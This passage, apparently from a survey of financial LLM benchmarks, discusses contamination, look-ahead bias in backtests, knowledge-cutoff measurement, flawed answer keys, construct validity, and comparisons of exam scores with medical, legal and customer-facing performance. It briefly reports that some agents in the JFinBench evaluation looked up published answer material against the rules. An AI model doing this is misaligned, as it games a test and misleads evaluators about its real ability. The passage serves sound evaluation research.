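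A lower score on altered questions is hard to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 89 programming tasks, and the model solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the modified versions. It may have relied on familiarity with the originals, or the modified tasks may have been harder. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple changes, after which a question can be solved the same way, from hard changes, which require a different method. Only simple changes allow a fair comparison between the two scores.

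Another method compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If the model does worse on the later questions, it may have memorised some of the earlier ones. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this drop can disappear. It used a language model to write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs, and on average scored about two points better. But on one set of fill-in-the-blank questions copied from paper abstracts, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 48.1% before the cutoff to 42.9% after it.

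The models' training data probably included many of the older exam papers, but the rewritten questions did not prompt the models to recall them. This is modestly good news for CFLUE and CFinBench, since rewording may have reduced the advantage of having seen the original exam. It also means that similar scores on questions from before and after a model's training cutoff do not show that a test is uncontaminated. This before-and-after comparison is impossible for current models on FinEval's original questions, which all date from 2023 or earlier, well before the models' cutoffs.

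### Private, renewed and altered questions

The simplest remedy is to keep the questions private. The questions and reference answers for Financial Touchstone, a test on company reports, were kept off the public web until release. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) relied on this when it compared 20 models. But outsiders have to trust that the answer key is right, as they do with FinEval's withheld answers. The protection is also incomplete when a tester uses a company's model over the internet, because the company receives the questions.

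Builders can instead replace the questions regularly. *JFinBench* uses official exam papers that became public after the models' stated cutoffs. Software converts each paper, and a person then checks every question against the original page, which took about two hours per exam. At that rate, a Chinese test could be renewed every year, as long as the exam boards publish their papers and answers. But a new paper may be easier than the last, so a rise from 85% to 88% could come from the paper and not the model. To find out, the tester would have to run some older models on the new paper, which is possible only while those models remain available.

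Even new questions can leak into a model's training data. Developers define training cutoffs in different ways, often don't publish them, and may train a model on later material after the stated date. Web access creates another risk, because an agent can look up the published answers, and the exam could then measure how well it finds the answer key. *JFinBench* prohibited this and checked the records of 11,556 attempts in one set-up. It found eight that had used answer material and scored them zero.

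A program could easily generate an almost unlimited number of variants by giving Mr Zhang a different salary and interest rate each time. But changing 1% to 1.37% would make the arithmetic harder, and other changes could make a wrong option correct, so builders have to check the variants and test their difficulty. Variants also work poorly for questions about rules, because changing a deadline from two months to three makes the statement false.

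### Predicting a past that the model has read about

A firm testing whether a model can predict share prices usually starts with a backtest, which applies a trading method to past data. The firm can hide all news from after the trading date, but it cannot remove what the model learned in training. Look-ahead bias arises when a forecast uses information from after the forecast date, such as training data that describes the market move being "predicted".

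In July 2020 the US government announced a $765 million loan to Kodak to make drug ingredients, and Kodak's shares rose about 318% during the next trading day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. A correct forecast from this model in a backtest with the original headline would therefore be weak evidence of good judgement.

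They turned this into a general measure by allowing a third answer, "unknown", and adding the other two probabilities:

recall = P(up) + P(down)

The score is near one when the model gives a definite direction and near zero when it answers that it doesn't know. Confident mistakes also count as recall, so the score shows only whether the model answers as if it remembers. The average score fell almost to zero in the year after the model's December 2023 cutoff.

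A more positive reading of a headline by the model predicted a next-day return about 0.21 percentage points higher. This effect was about a third stronger where recall was one standard deviation above average. The increase disappeared after the cutoff, as expected if memory had caused it, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because recall was then close to zero for nearly every company, leaving little variation to study.

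The effect on trading results can be large. Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five trading agents on GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023, over half-year periods in 2021 and 2024. The market rose by 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second. Two half-years are a small sample, and different shares may have led the market in each, so memory may not explain the whole fall. But GPT-4o and two other models also answered 85% to 93% of questions about past prices and market events correctly, on average across question types, so they clearly remembered a lot.

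Hiding the dates does not solve the problem. In *MemTrial* (2026), a portfolio that GPT-4.1 mini drafted without seeing dates did better than an equal split across assets before the model's training cutoff and worse after it. The model may have recognised the period from the figures. A more thorough solution is to train a separate model for each date on text available at the time. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this and found that later text raised the portfolio return of its instruction-following model from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Training so many models is expensive, and they are much smaller than the models a firm would want to use.

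Without dated models, a firm has to test on events after the model's training cutoff. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) cites Ludwig and colleagues' argument that a language model is suitable for prediction only if its training data excludes the test sample, which outsiders can rarely verify. A live market test avoids the problem but takes months to produce results.

### How recent is a model's financial knowledge?

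Testing a model on events from after its training requires knowing when its knowledge ends. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 9,000 four-option questions about financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026. Each of the 45 months has 200 questions, half in Chinese about China and half in English about the United States. The questions cover the economy and policy, industries, market movements and individual assets.

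One question asks how many new-energy passenger cars Chinese dealers sold in July 2024, with options from 758,000 to 878,000. The correct answer is 878,000. General knowledge of the car market would hardly help a model choose between such similar figures, so a correct answer suggests that the model either guessed or had seen the number.

Each model answers every question three times without tools. The researchers plot its accuracy by month and test whether it declines. They then fit a line that starts at a high level, falls steadily and settles at a low level. The first month at the low level is the model's measured boundary. If accuracy is 60% until January and 30% from April onwards, the fitted values for February and March are 50% and 40%, and the boundary is April.

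| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Range when questions are resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | None found | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
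| Qwen3.8-27B | None found | March 2026 | February to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

The boundary for GPT-5.6 Sol is four months later than OpenAI's stated date. The two dates don't necessarily conflict, because the boundary marks the end of the decline, and the model's knowledge may taper off over the months before it. But a firm that relied on the stated date and started a backtest in March 2026 could include months partly covered by the model's training data.

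Harder questions in the later months could also cause a decline. The researchers checked this by giving the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models, whose accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Sol's accuracy fell by 46.8 points between the first and last four months of its test window, while the older models' accuracy fell by 3.3. Question difficulty therefore explains very little of Sol's decline. The method works less well for models that had low accuracy to begin with. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 37.0% in the month before its boundary and 27.2% at the boundary, which helps explain its wide range.

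Some models did worse on questions about China than on questions about the United States. GPT-6 Astra averaged 57.4% on the Chinese questions and 67.1% on the American ones, while DeepSeek scored almost the same on both. The test can't show whether the language or the market causes such gaps, because every question about China is in Chinese.

Li, Wan and colleagues also asked models for the earnings per share of 50 American companies. Sol's answers were close enough 87.3% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31.3% of the time for results published after its boundary. When Sol forecast earnings from older reports, its error was also higher for the later period, but the increase was about the same as for an older model that had no knowledge of either period. A model that can recall a result does not always forecast it better, so each task needs its own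 test for look-ahead bias.

### Answers that were once right

A benchmark's answer key can become outdated when tax rates, listing rules or accounting standards change. For example, China's revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, gives shareholders of a new limited company five years to pay in the capital they have promised. The previous law set no general deadline, so the key to a 2023 question on this point could now be wrong.

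Outdated answer keys favour models with outdated information. Suppose the rules behind eight of 100 tax questions have changed. A model that applies the old rules can score 100%, while one that correctly applies the current rules scores 92%. An agent that looks up the law, as a bank would want it to, would also lose marks. These errors will mostly affect subjects such as tax law and professional qualifications, and hardly affect microeconomics.

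The prompt can state which date's law applies. *JFinBench*, for example, tells the model to apply the laws in force on 1 April 2026. Naming the original date in an old question makes its answer key correct again, but the question then tests knowledge of past law. That may be useful for an auditor examining old accounts, but not for a customer about to file a tax return. To test current advice, someone has to check each answer in the key against the present rules and record the date. Without such dates, a reader can't tell whether a model lost marks on tax because it used outdated rules or because the key was outdated.

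### Answers that were never right

Other answer keys are wrong from the start, like the 80% profit rate in one of FinEval's agent items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that builders rarely revisit their answers after release and often copy items from older tests, errors included. FinEval's builders adapted its security questions from SecEval and could have copied errors with them.

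Auditors can't reread every question in a large test, so they look for suspicious ones first. One way is to use item response theory, a statistical method that relates the chance of a correct answer to the ability of the person or model taking the test. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. The audit applied this method to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a problem. In the wider group of flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Even 3% would be about 250 items in a test as large as FinEval, so passing this kind of screen doesn't make an answer key reliable.

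A language model can also do the first check for errors. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K along with the answer keys and several models' answers, and people then checked its findings. About 30 questions were invalid. Roughly 28 of them had marking problems, such as a program rejecting a correct answer, and only about one had a wrong key.

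Some questions can't be answered from the information given. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found such questions in its audit of a test of medical calculations, and suggests keeping them but changing the reference answer to "not available". The same change would suit a financial question that asks for a return but leaves out the purchase price, since a good assistant should notice that the price is missing.

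Wrong answer keys also lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores about 97%, while one that has memorised the published answers scores 100%. A score above this ceiling is a reason to suspect contamination, or at least that the model and the key share some errors. The item response audit also checks which models agree unusually often with wrong keys.

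## When does a good exam score predict good performance in use?

Suppose a model scores 95% on a financial exam with fresh questions and a correct answer key. The model may know the rules and be able to apply them to a bank customer's file, or it may only be good at picking one of four options. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the test's builders say they are measuring. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as depression directly and so rely on questionnaires.

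### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers look for several kinds of evidence that a test is valid:

- Content validity means that the items cover the important parts of the ability. A test for loan officers with fifty questions on interest calculations and none on checking a borrower's documents would have little of it.
- Predictive validity means that scores forecast later performance. A bank could test ten models, have each draft 200 credit memos over the next three months, and see whether the high scorers made fewer mistakes.
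- Ecological validity means that the test resembles the setting of use. A fund customer who writes "can I get my money out before the holiday?" doesn't name the fund or offer options A to D.
- Convergent validity means that scores agree with other tests of the same ability. Qwen2.5-72B beats XuanYuan3-70B on both FinEval and FinanceIQ, which is a small piece of such evidence.
- Discriminant validity means that scores agree less with tests of other abilities. If models' securities scores followed their physics scores as closely as their insurance scores, the securities exam would mostly measure general ability.

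Predictive evidence, which compares exam scores with performance at work, is the most useful kind for a bank. It is also the hardest to get, because someone has to measure that performance. Convergent evidence, which compares scores on different exams, is easier to get but can mislead. Two exams that draw on mock papers and use four-option questions may agree because they share the same faults.

Philosophers also disagree about what it means for a test to measure an ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. For Borsboom, a test is valid only if the ability exists in the test-taker and causes the score. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the score. Cronbach and Meehl, who introduced the term "construct validity" in 1955, define an ability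 by its relations to other abilities, so a test is valid if its scores correlate with other measures as a theory of those relations predicts.

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models, because it requires no claim about what exists inside a model and because it is easy to run one model through many tests. For a bank, Messick and Kane's account seems more practical. The same FinEval score might justify using a model to draft quiz questions for trainees but not to advise pensioners. Freiesleben accepts that Messick and Kane's account is more useful once people ask about the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

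### Why a pass is better evidence about a person

Someone who passes a fund-sales exam can usually also read an account statement, remember what the client said ten minutes ago and ask for a missing form. The exam doesn't test these abilities and doesn't need to, because in people they tend to go together. Freiesleben describes a well-supported theory of human cognition in which reasoning, memory and other broad abilities correlate. Readers of a benchmark score tend to expect the same correlation in models, usually without evidence.

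Suppose 90% of the people who pass an exam would notice a missing document in a client's file, compared with 60% of those who fail. An employer who hires only people who passed will get staff who are more likely to notice. But if 70% of models would notice it whether or not they passed, choosing a model by its exam result wouldn't help with this part of the job. Finding out whether models are like this requires testing them on the task as well as the exam.

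Employers also know more about a person than the exam result. *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* points out that doctors take practical tests and complete years of mandatory experience as well as sitting written exams. Exam boards have had decades to study how their candidates perform later. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) cite research on whether US medical licensing exam scores are related to doctors' later professional success. They see no compelling reason to assume that such exams work the same way for models. Similar research on models would quickly go out of date, since developers replace models every few months.

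### What 445 benchmarks offer as evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025) is the largest review so far of how benchmark builders deal with validity. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced them to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. A team of 29 experts read these 522, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each one's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

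About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested (about 37% of all the benchmarks). Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a request into a working database query. About 37% used representative tasks, such as exam-style questions, and about 41% used at least some artificial tasks.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of validity. This count is generous because it includes builders who suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. All these percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 on 46 papers). The sample excludes tests that companies publish outside the conferences.

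The review covers papers up to 2024, so it misses the enlarged FinEval, but its eight recommendations can serve as a checklist for it.

| Recommendation | What FinEval does well | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | A list of courses and exams sets out the academic knowledge | The "agent" part includes exercises that need no tools |
| Measure only that ability | Four-option questions are simple to answer | Event extraction partly tests whether a model guesses the expected format |
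| Choose representative items | The 2025 test set is a sample of the whole collection | The collection depends on which mock papers the team could find |
| Explain reused material | The team names SecEval as its source for security | The borrowed topics are about computer security in general |
| Prepare for contamination | The team withheld the test answers in 2023 | Many of the mock exams were already public |
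| Use statistics | Each part has its own score | The tables give averages without margins of error |
| Analyse errors | The team prints and classifies models' mistakes | One of the "mistakes" was a correct answer |
| Justify validity | The team compares models with students and experts | The comparison uses test questions, not work |

The last row matters most for a bank. Margins of error would make FinEval's scores easier to interpret but no more relevant to the bank's business. To show relevance, the team would have to compare the scores with how well the same models performed outside the test.

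Some improvements would take much less work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend separately testing the skills that a question requires. In FinEval, a tester could ask each tax question twice, once alone and once with the relevant rule above it. A model that succeeds only with the rule lacks knowledge that a search tool could supply. If a model fails both times, it probably can't apply the rule, and a search tool won't help.

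### Estimating abilities from many scores

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, proposes to measure validity statistically. The starting point is factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer hidden abilities from the correlations between tests. For one model, the basic equation is:

x = Lf + e

Here *x* is the list of the model's test scores, *f* is the list of its hidden abilities, *L* shows how strongly each test depends on each ability, and *e* is error specific to each test, caused, for example, by confusing wording.

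Suppose that scores on securities, insurance and physics exams all depend on general ability with a weight of 0.7. Securities and insurance scores also depend on a separate financial ability, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. If the two abilities are uncorrelated and all scores are standardized, securities and physics scores will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and securities and insurance scores at 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.69. The extra 0.20 is evidence that the two finance exams have something in common besides general ability.

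Language models complicate this because larger ones do better at almost everything, so a supposed ability may only be a stand-in for size. Kearns therefore adds the number of parameters, *n*, to the equation:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

*B′* contains all the models' scores, rescaled to allow for an S-shaped rise with model size; *w* is how much each ability grows with size; and *E* is again error. The scores come from 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks, such as counting objects, working out dates and spotting sarcasm.

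Size explains only part of the agreement between tasks, whose average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for it. Under the ordinary method, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns's model instead yielded three main abilities, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. These abilities roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning, and keeping track of several steps.

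In Kearns's thesis, the S-shaped curve, not the size term, probably broke up the dominant ability. A version with the curve but without size found almost the same three abilities, with 41%, 37% and 14%. This casts doubt on Kearns's conclusion that the dominant ability was a stand-in for size.

Kearns also estimated each model's abilities from 18 tasks and used them to predict the top fifth of scores on the remaining task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The improvement over the earlier method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

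None of the 19 tasks is financial. The same analysis of FinEval's subjects, FinanceIQ and some physics and medical exams would show whether models have a financial ability separate from their general ability, with far better evidence than the four models in C-Eval's breakdown provide. It would test only convergent and discriminant validity, because correlations between exams can't show whether any exam predicts how well a model does a job.

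### Medical exams and hospital records

Medicine has better evidence on whether exam scores predict performance in use, partly because hospitals keep detailed records of real decisions. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. The leading models scored 84 to 90% on tests in the style of the US licensing exam, but 45 to 69% on tests meant to resemble practice, such as conversations with patients.

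The gap in scores between the two groups of tests is hard to interpret because they use different questions, models and scoring rules. Harder questions would lower scores even on a test that had nothing to do with practice. One cited study gives a fairer comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% in multi-turn dialogues.

Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA, a benchmark of licensing-exam questions, with hospital records from a large academic medical centre. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten notes in which the doctor's treatment plan included the same drug or diagnosis. They then tested seven models on the questions and the matched cases.

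Their main measure is a model's accuracy on cases matched to questions it answered correctly. The final column below is calculated from their other figures, assuming they all cover the same questions. If *m* is the MedQA score, *r* the score on all hospital cases and *α* the score on cases matched to correct answers, the score on the remaining cases is (*r* − *αm*)/(1 − *m*). For PMY MedLlama this is (0.36 − 0.45 × 0.75)/0.25, or about 9%.

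| Model | MedQA, % | All hospital cases, % | Cases after a correct MedQA answer, % | Cases after a wrong MedQA answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

MedQA scores did not help in choosing between these models. The correlation between the first two columns of scores is about zero, and Llama 3 did best on the hospital cases despite having the second-lowest exam score. However, seven models are too few to show that there is no relationship, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which probably explains part of its low score.

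Alaa and colleagues also examine whether a correct exam answer predicts success on similar real cases. For four of the seven models, accuracy was much higher on cases where the model had answered the matching exam question correctly than on cases where it had answered wrongly. PMY MedLlama was about five times as likely to get a case right after a correct answer. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct answer predicts little, because accuracy after correct answers is only slightly above accuracy on all cases, but the figure for all cases includes the cases after correct answers. Even so, six of the seven models failed more than half of the cases on topics where they had passed the exam question.

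Some of those failures may come from the method. A drug can appear in a treatment plan for reasons unrelated to the exam question, so some matches are probably poor. The hospital cases also had no answer options, and the models' scores on MedQA fell as the number of options grew. Other failures probably reflect real differences in content. Hospital notes contained many more medical concepts than the exam's descriptions, and MedQA had too many questions on diagnosis and too few on treatment. A loan file with pages of irrelevant correspondence probably differs from a banking exam question in a similar way.

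### When members of the public use the model

Tests on hospital records show how a model performs alone, but many models will be used by a person who decides what to type and what to believe. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of use at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

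The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant judged up to two scenarios, choosing an action and naming the conditions behind that choice. This gave 600 responses per group.

On their own, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and were worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

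In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations. When they failed to, it was often because the user had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate.

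The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Few people who had passed a medical exam would give such different answers to the same question.

The gap between 95% and 34% may exaggerate the problem. A response counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favoured responses that named more conditions, and participants named only 1.3 on average. They were also paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms, and people who are really ill might try harder. But these objections don't explain why the control group, under the same circumstances, did at least as well without a language model.

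Bean, Payne and colleagues then checked whether exam scores would have predicted the results. They tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that the scores were largely uncorrelated with users' success. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results on individual scenarios did not predict which ones real people would find hard.

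The models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions and give more consistent advice, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The finding about method is more durable: the problem appeared in a trial with real users but not in the exam or the simulation.

### Legal exams and court cases

The results from law are more favourable to exams. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and model settings on 861 legal exam questions, most of them American, and on 276 tasks based on 56 real Chinese judgments. In each case task, the model received a summary of the facts and had to argue for or against the court's treatment of one issue, without using search. GPT-5.5 marked the arguments on whether they cited relevant material, followed the instructions, kept to the given facts and reasoned soundly.

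Exam and case scores had a correlation of 0.82, so exam scores accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in case scores. The sample had only 28 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.93. Removing one very weak model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, lowers the correlation in the published scores to about 0.72.

The exam was much less useful for a firm choosing among good models. The seven models that did best on the exam scored between 80 and 88 on it, but between 73 and 93 on the cases. Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 both scored 74.4 on the exam, but Grok 4.5 scored ten points higher on the cases.

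Some of these differences may come from using GPT-5.5 as the judge. Two practising lawyers marked the answers to ten of the case tasks, and their marks for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.31 with GPT-5.5's. On those answers, GPT-5.5 gave 91.7 to GPT-5.4 Mini, a model from its own family, and 70.8 to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, while the lawyers gave them 76.7 and 82.5. When humans mark both the exams and the cases, the correlation between the two scores across the 28 models is about 0.70, or 0.56 without LLaMA 3.1 8B. These figures suggest that the exam is a moderately good guide to this kind of legal work, though ten tasks is a very small sample.

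Han and colleagues also compared how well the legal exam and C-Eval, the general Chinese exam, predicted case scores. Across the 14 models with usable C-Eval scores, the correlation with case scores was 0.81 for C-Eval and 0.83 for the Chinese legal questions. Without LLaMA 3.1 8B, the correlation fell to 0.62 for the legal questions and −0.52 for C-Eval. The comparison is exploratory, and some of the C-Eval scores belong to different versions of the models, but it is one of the few direct signs that an exam in a field can predict performance in that field better than a general exam.

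In one case, the models had to defend a court's refusal to order a second expert appraisal in a medical dispute. Several cited suitable rules but strengthened the argument with details of the first appraisal that were not in the facts they were given. A model can't add unsupported details when it answers a four-option exam question, but it can when it writes a credit memo. If it writes that an auditor has checked the accounts when the file contains no audit, the lender could make a bad loan.

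The case tasks are also easier than a lawyer's whole job, because someone had already picked out the issue and summarised the facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that legal benchmarks test reasoning on material a lawyer has prepared. They may therefore be a reasonable guide for a lawyer using a model on a client's case, but not for people representing themselves in court. The Oxford results fit this argument. In finance, an exam score is probably better evidence about a model that helps an experienced analyst than about one that talks directly to savers.

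### What exam tests are still good for

Gong and colleagues list sensible reasons why exams remain popular: low cost, standard conditions and repeatable results. A bank can rerun an exam overnight whenever its supplier updates the model, and a sudden drop in the score on insurance questions would be a good reason to delay the update. Marking is also more reliable. In *LegalScope*, automatic marks for exam answers correlated at 0.91 with human marks, far higher than for the case arguments.

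The argument from cost has limits, though. The Oxford researchers collected their data in under eight weeks and paid participants about £2,900 in total. Doctors' time and software cost extra, but a large bank could easily afford a trial of this size before offering a model to millions of customers.

A better defence of exams is that failure on basic questions can be informative even when success is not. In the hospital comparison, PMY MedLlama failed about 91% of the cases on topics where it had answered the exam question wrongly. If a financial language model answers in an exam that a company has one month to call a shareholders' meeting, when the correct answer is two, it will probably give a company secretary the same wrong answer. An exam can therefore rule out weak models at low cost, leaving fewer for expensive trials.

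A wrong exam answer does not always predict failure in use. Chimera Llama and Llama 3 got about 40% of the cases right after answering the exam question wrong. A model with a search tool may also be able to look up the rule, so the tester should repeat the failed questions with the tools the model will have in use.

Financial firms could measure how well an exam predicts performance on their own work. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. A bank could do the same with closed files. For each FinEval question on tax or lending, its staff would pick ten old cases that depended on the same rule, remove the outcomes, and record how often a model got the cases right after answering the exam question correctly and after answering it wrongly. The bank could then drop questions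 from its own version of the test if the two rates did not differ.

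## How do models handle real customers' questions and live markets?

Banks that test models on their private files rarely publish the results. The closest public substitute in Chinese finance is BizFinBench, which uses questions from users of iwencai, a stock-information app. The app belongs to the same group of companies as HiThink Research, which built the test.

### From app queries to test items

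For the first version in 2025, Lu and colleagues had financial experts pick nine categories of question that cover more than 90% of the app's queries. GPT-4o removed incomplete queries and wrote extra ones for the scarce categories. A query such as "Why did Tesla stock soar?" has no date, so the team looked up when the user had sent it and added prices and news from that time. They also added distractors, such as bad news during a rally or stories about unrelated companies. A language model drafted the answers, and the team kept an item only if three experts agreed on it. None of the 25 models tested led on every task.

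The second version, BizFinBench.v2 (2026), has 28,860 questions about Chinese and American shares. Guo and colleagues prepared the questions for its eight offline tasks in three stages:

1. Software grouped similar queries from the platform into task types and removed personal and sensitive company data.
2. Ten front-line staff, each with more than five years' experience, read the items one by one and discarded invalid or duplicate ones. They kept typos and irrelevant details, because real queries contain them.
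3. Six experts with more than ten years in the industry cross-checked the rest in three groups.

The two online tasks, price prediction and running a portfolio, use live market data instead.

This source is more realistic than mock exams, but it was a lot to screen. The offline questions contain about 154 million tokens. If the ten staff divided them equally and read 400 tokens a minute, each would have needed about four months of full-time work, so they probably skimmed the longer items. The researchers acknowledge that the grouping step can also drop rare types of query. A rare query may matter more to a financial firm than a common one, for example if a customer has just lost their savings to fraud.

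The finished items are also less like customers' messages than the description suggests. Most give the model a role, several tables or news stories, and a strict output format. One event-ordering item is about an "International Financial Stability Council", which does not appear to exist, so at least some of the material is probably invented.

### Two tasks up close

In one task, the model has to find the news behind a sudden move in a share price. One question is why shares in the camera maker Insta360 surged on 1 July 2025. The reference answer consists of the company's 67% share of the world market for panoramic cameras, the 71% of its revenue that comes from abroad, and its plan for a research centre in Shenzhen. The tested model chose a story about semiconductor funds and was marked wrong.

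The model's choice was poor, since Insta360 makes cameras, but the reference answer is hardly better. The market share and the research centre come from prospectuses dated May and June, and the revenue figure from the 2024 annual report. Investors had known all three facts for weeks, so these are reasons to like the company but don't explain a jump on one particular day. The model sensibly rejected the market-share figure as old news. The researchers' commentary also treats foreign revenue combined with a stronger yuan as a benefit, although a stronger yuan normally reduces the value of a Chinese exporter's foreign sales.

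In another task, the model rates how panicked an investor is, from 0 to 100, based on the investor's holdings, recent trades and questions, along with market data and news. In one example, a cautious investor asks whether to take profits on a share that has risen and whether to sell one that has done badly. The reference score is 25.7, which must fall within 10% of the model's score, so answers from about 23.4 to 28.5 are correct and an answer of 30 gets no credit.

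Few people could justify rating someone's mood 25.7 rather than 30. Because the allowed error is a percentage of the true score, calm customers are also harder to rate than panicked ones. The margin is about one point for a true score of 10 and eight points for a true score of 80. In the first published results, the best model got 23.5% of these questions right and the human experts got 57.9%. Low scores on this task are therefore weak evidence that a model would misread a worried customer.

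Guo and colleagues did not publish the criteria that reviewers used to accept or reject offline items, citing business privacy. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the Insta360 answer met those criteria or was accepted by mistake.

### Is 84.8% a sensible pass mark?

GPT-5 had the highest average of the 21 models, 61.5%. Two financial experts who had not helped to build the test averaged 84.8%.

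| Task | Questions | GPT-5, % | Experts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the news behind a price move | 3,963 | 54.2 | 92.6 |
| Match statements to earlier conversations | 4,497 | 90.8 | 98.0 |
| Check statements against data | 3,803 | 68.3 | 94.5 |
| Calculate financial figures | 2,000 | 89.2 | 100 |
| Put events in order | 3,944 | 62.0 | 91.7 |
| Calculate the result of a "what if" | 604 | 83.9 | 100 |
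| Rate an investor's panic | 4,000 | 18.8 | 57.9 |
| Rank companies by their accounts | 2,000 | 54.1 | 96.0 |
| Predict a closing price | 4,049 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Average of the nine tasks | | 61.5 | 84.8 |

The experts' lead is large on most tasks, and some of it is surely real. But GPT-5 dates from 2025 and several of the other models from 2024, so current models may have closed part of the gap. Some models also lost marks because of strict answer formats.

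Guo and colleagues call the experts' average score, 84.8%, the practical requirement of business. This is a poor pass mark, because it averages very different tasks. The experts scored above 91% on seven tasks and got every calculation right, but they did much worse at rating panic and predicting prices, which lowered their average. A model could reach the same average with 90% on the seven tasks and about 67% on the other two. It would then pass despite getting one calculation in ten wrong, which no securities firm should accept from software that does calculations for clients.

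Two experts are also too few to represent a profession. Their scores presumably come from a sample of the questions, since the company-ranking task alone contains about 39 million tokens. Their 96% on that task is surprisingly high, because analysts often disagree about which companies are in better financial shape, and four companies can be ranked in 24 ways. The experts may share conventions with the people who wrote the answers, and a model cannot learn those conventions from the question.

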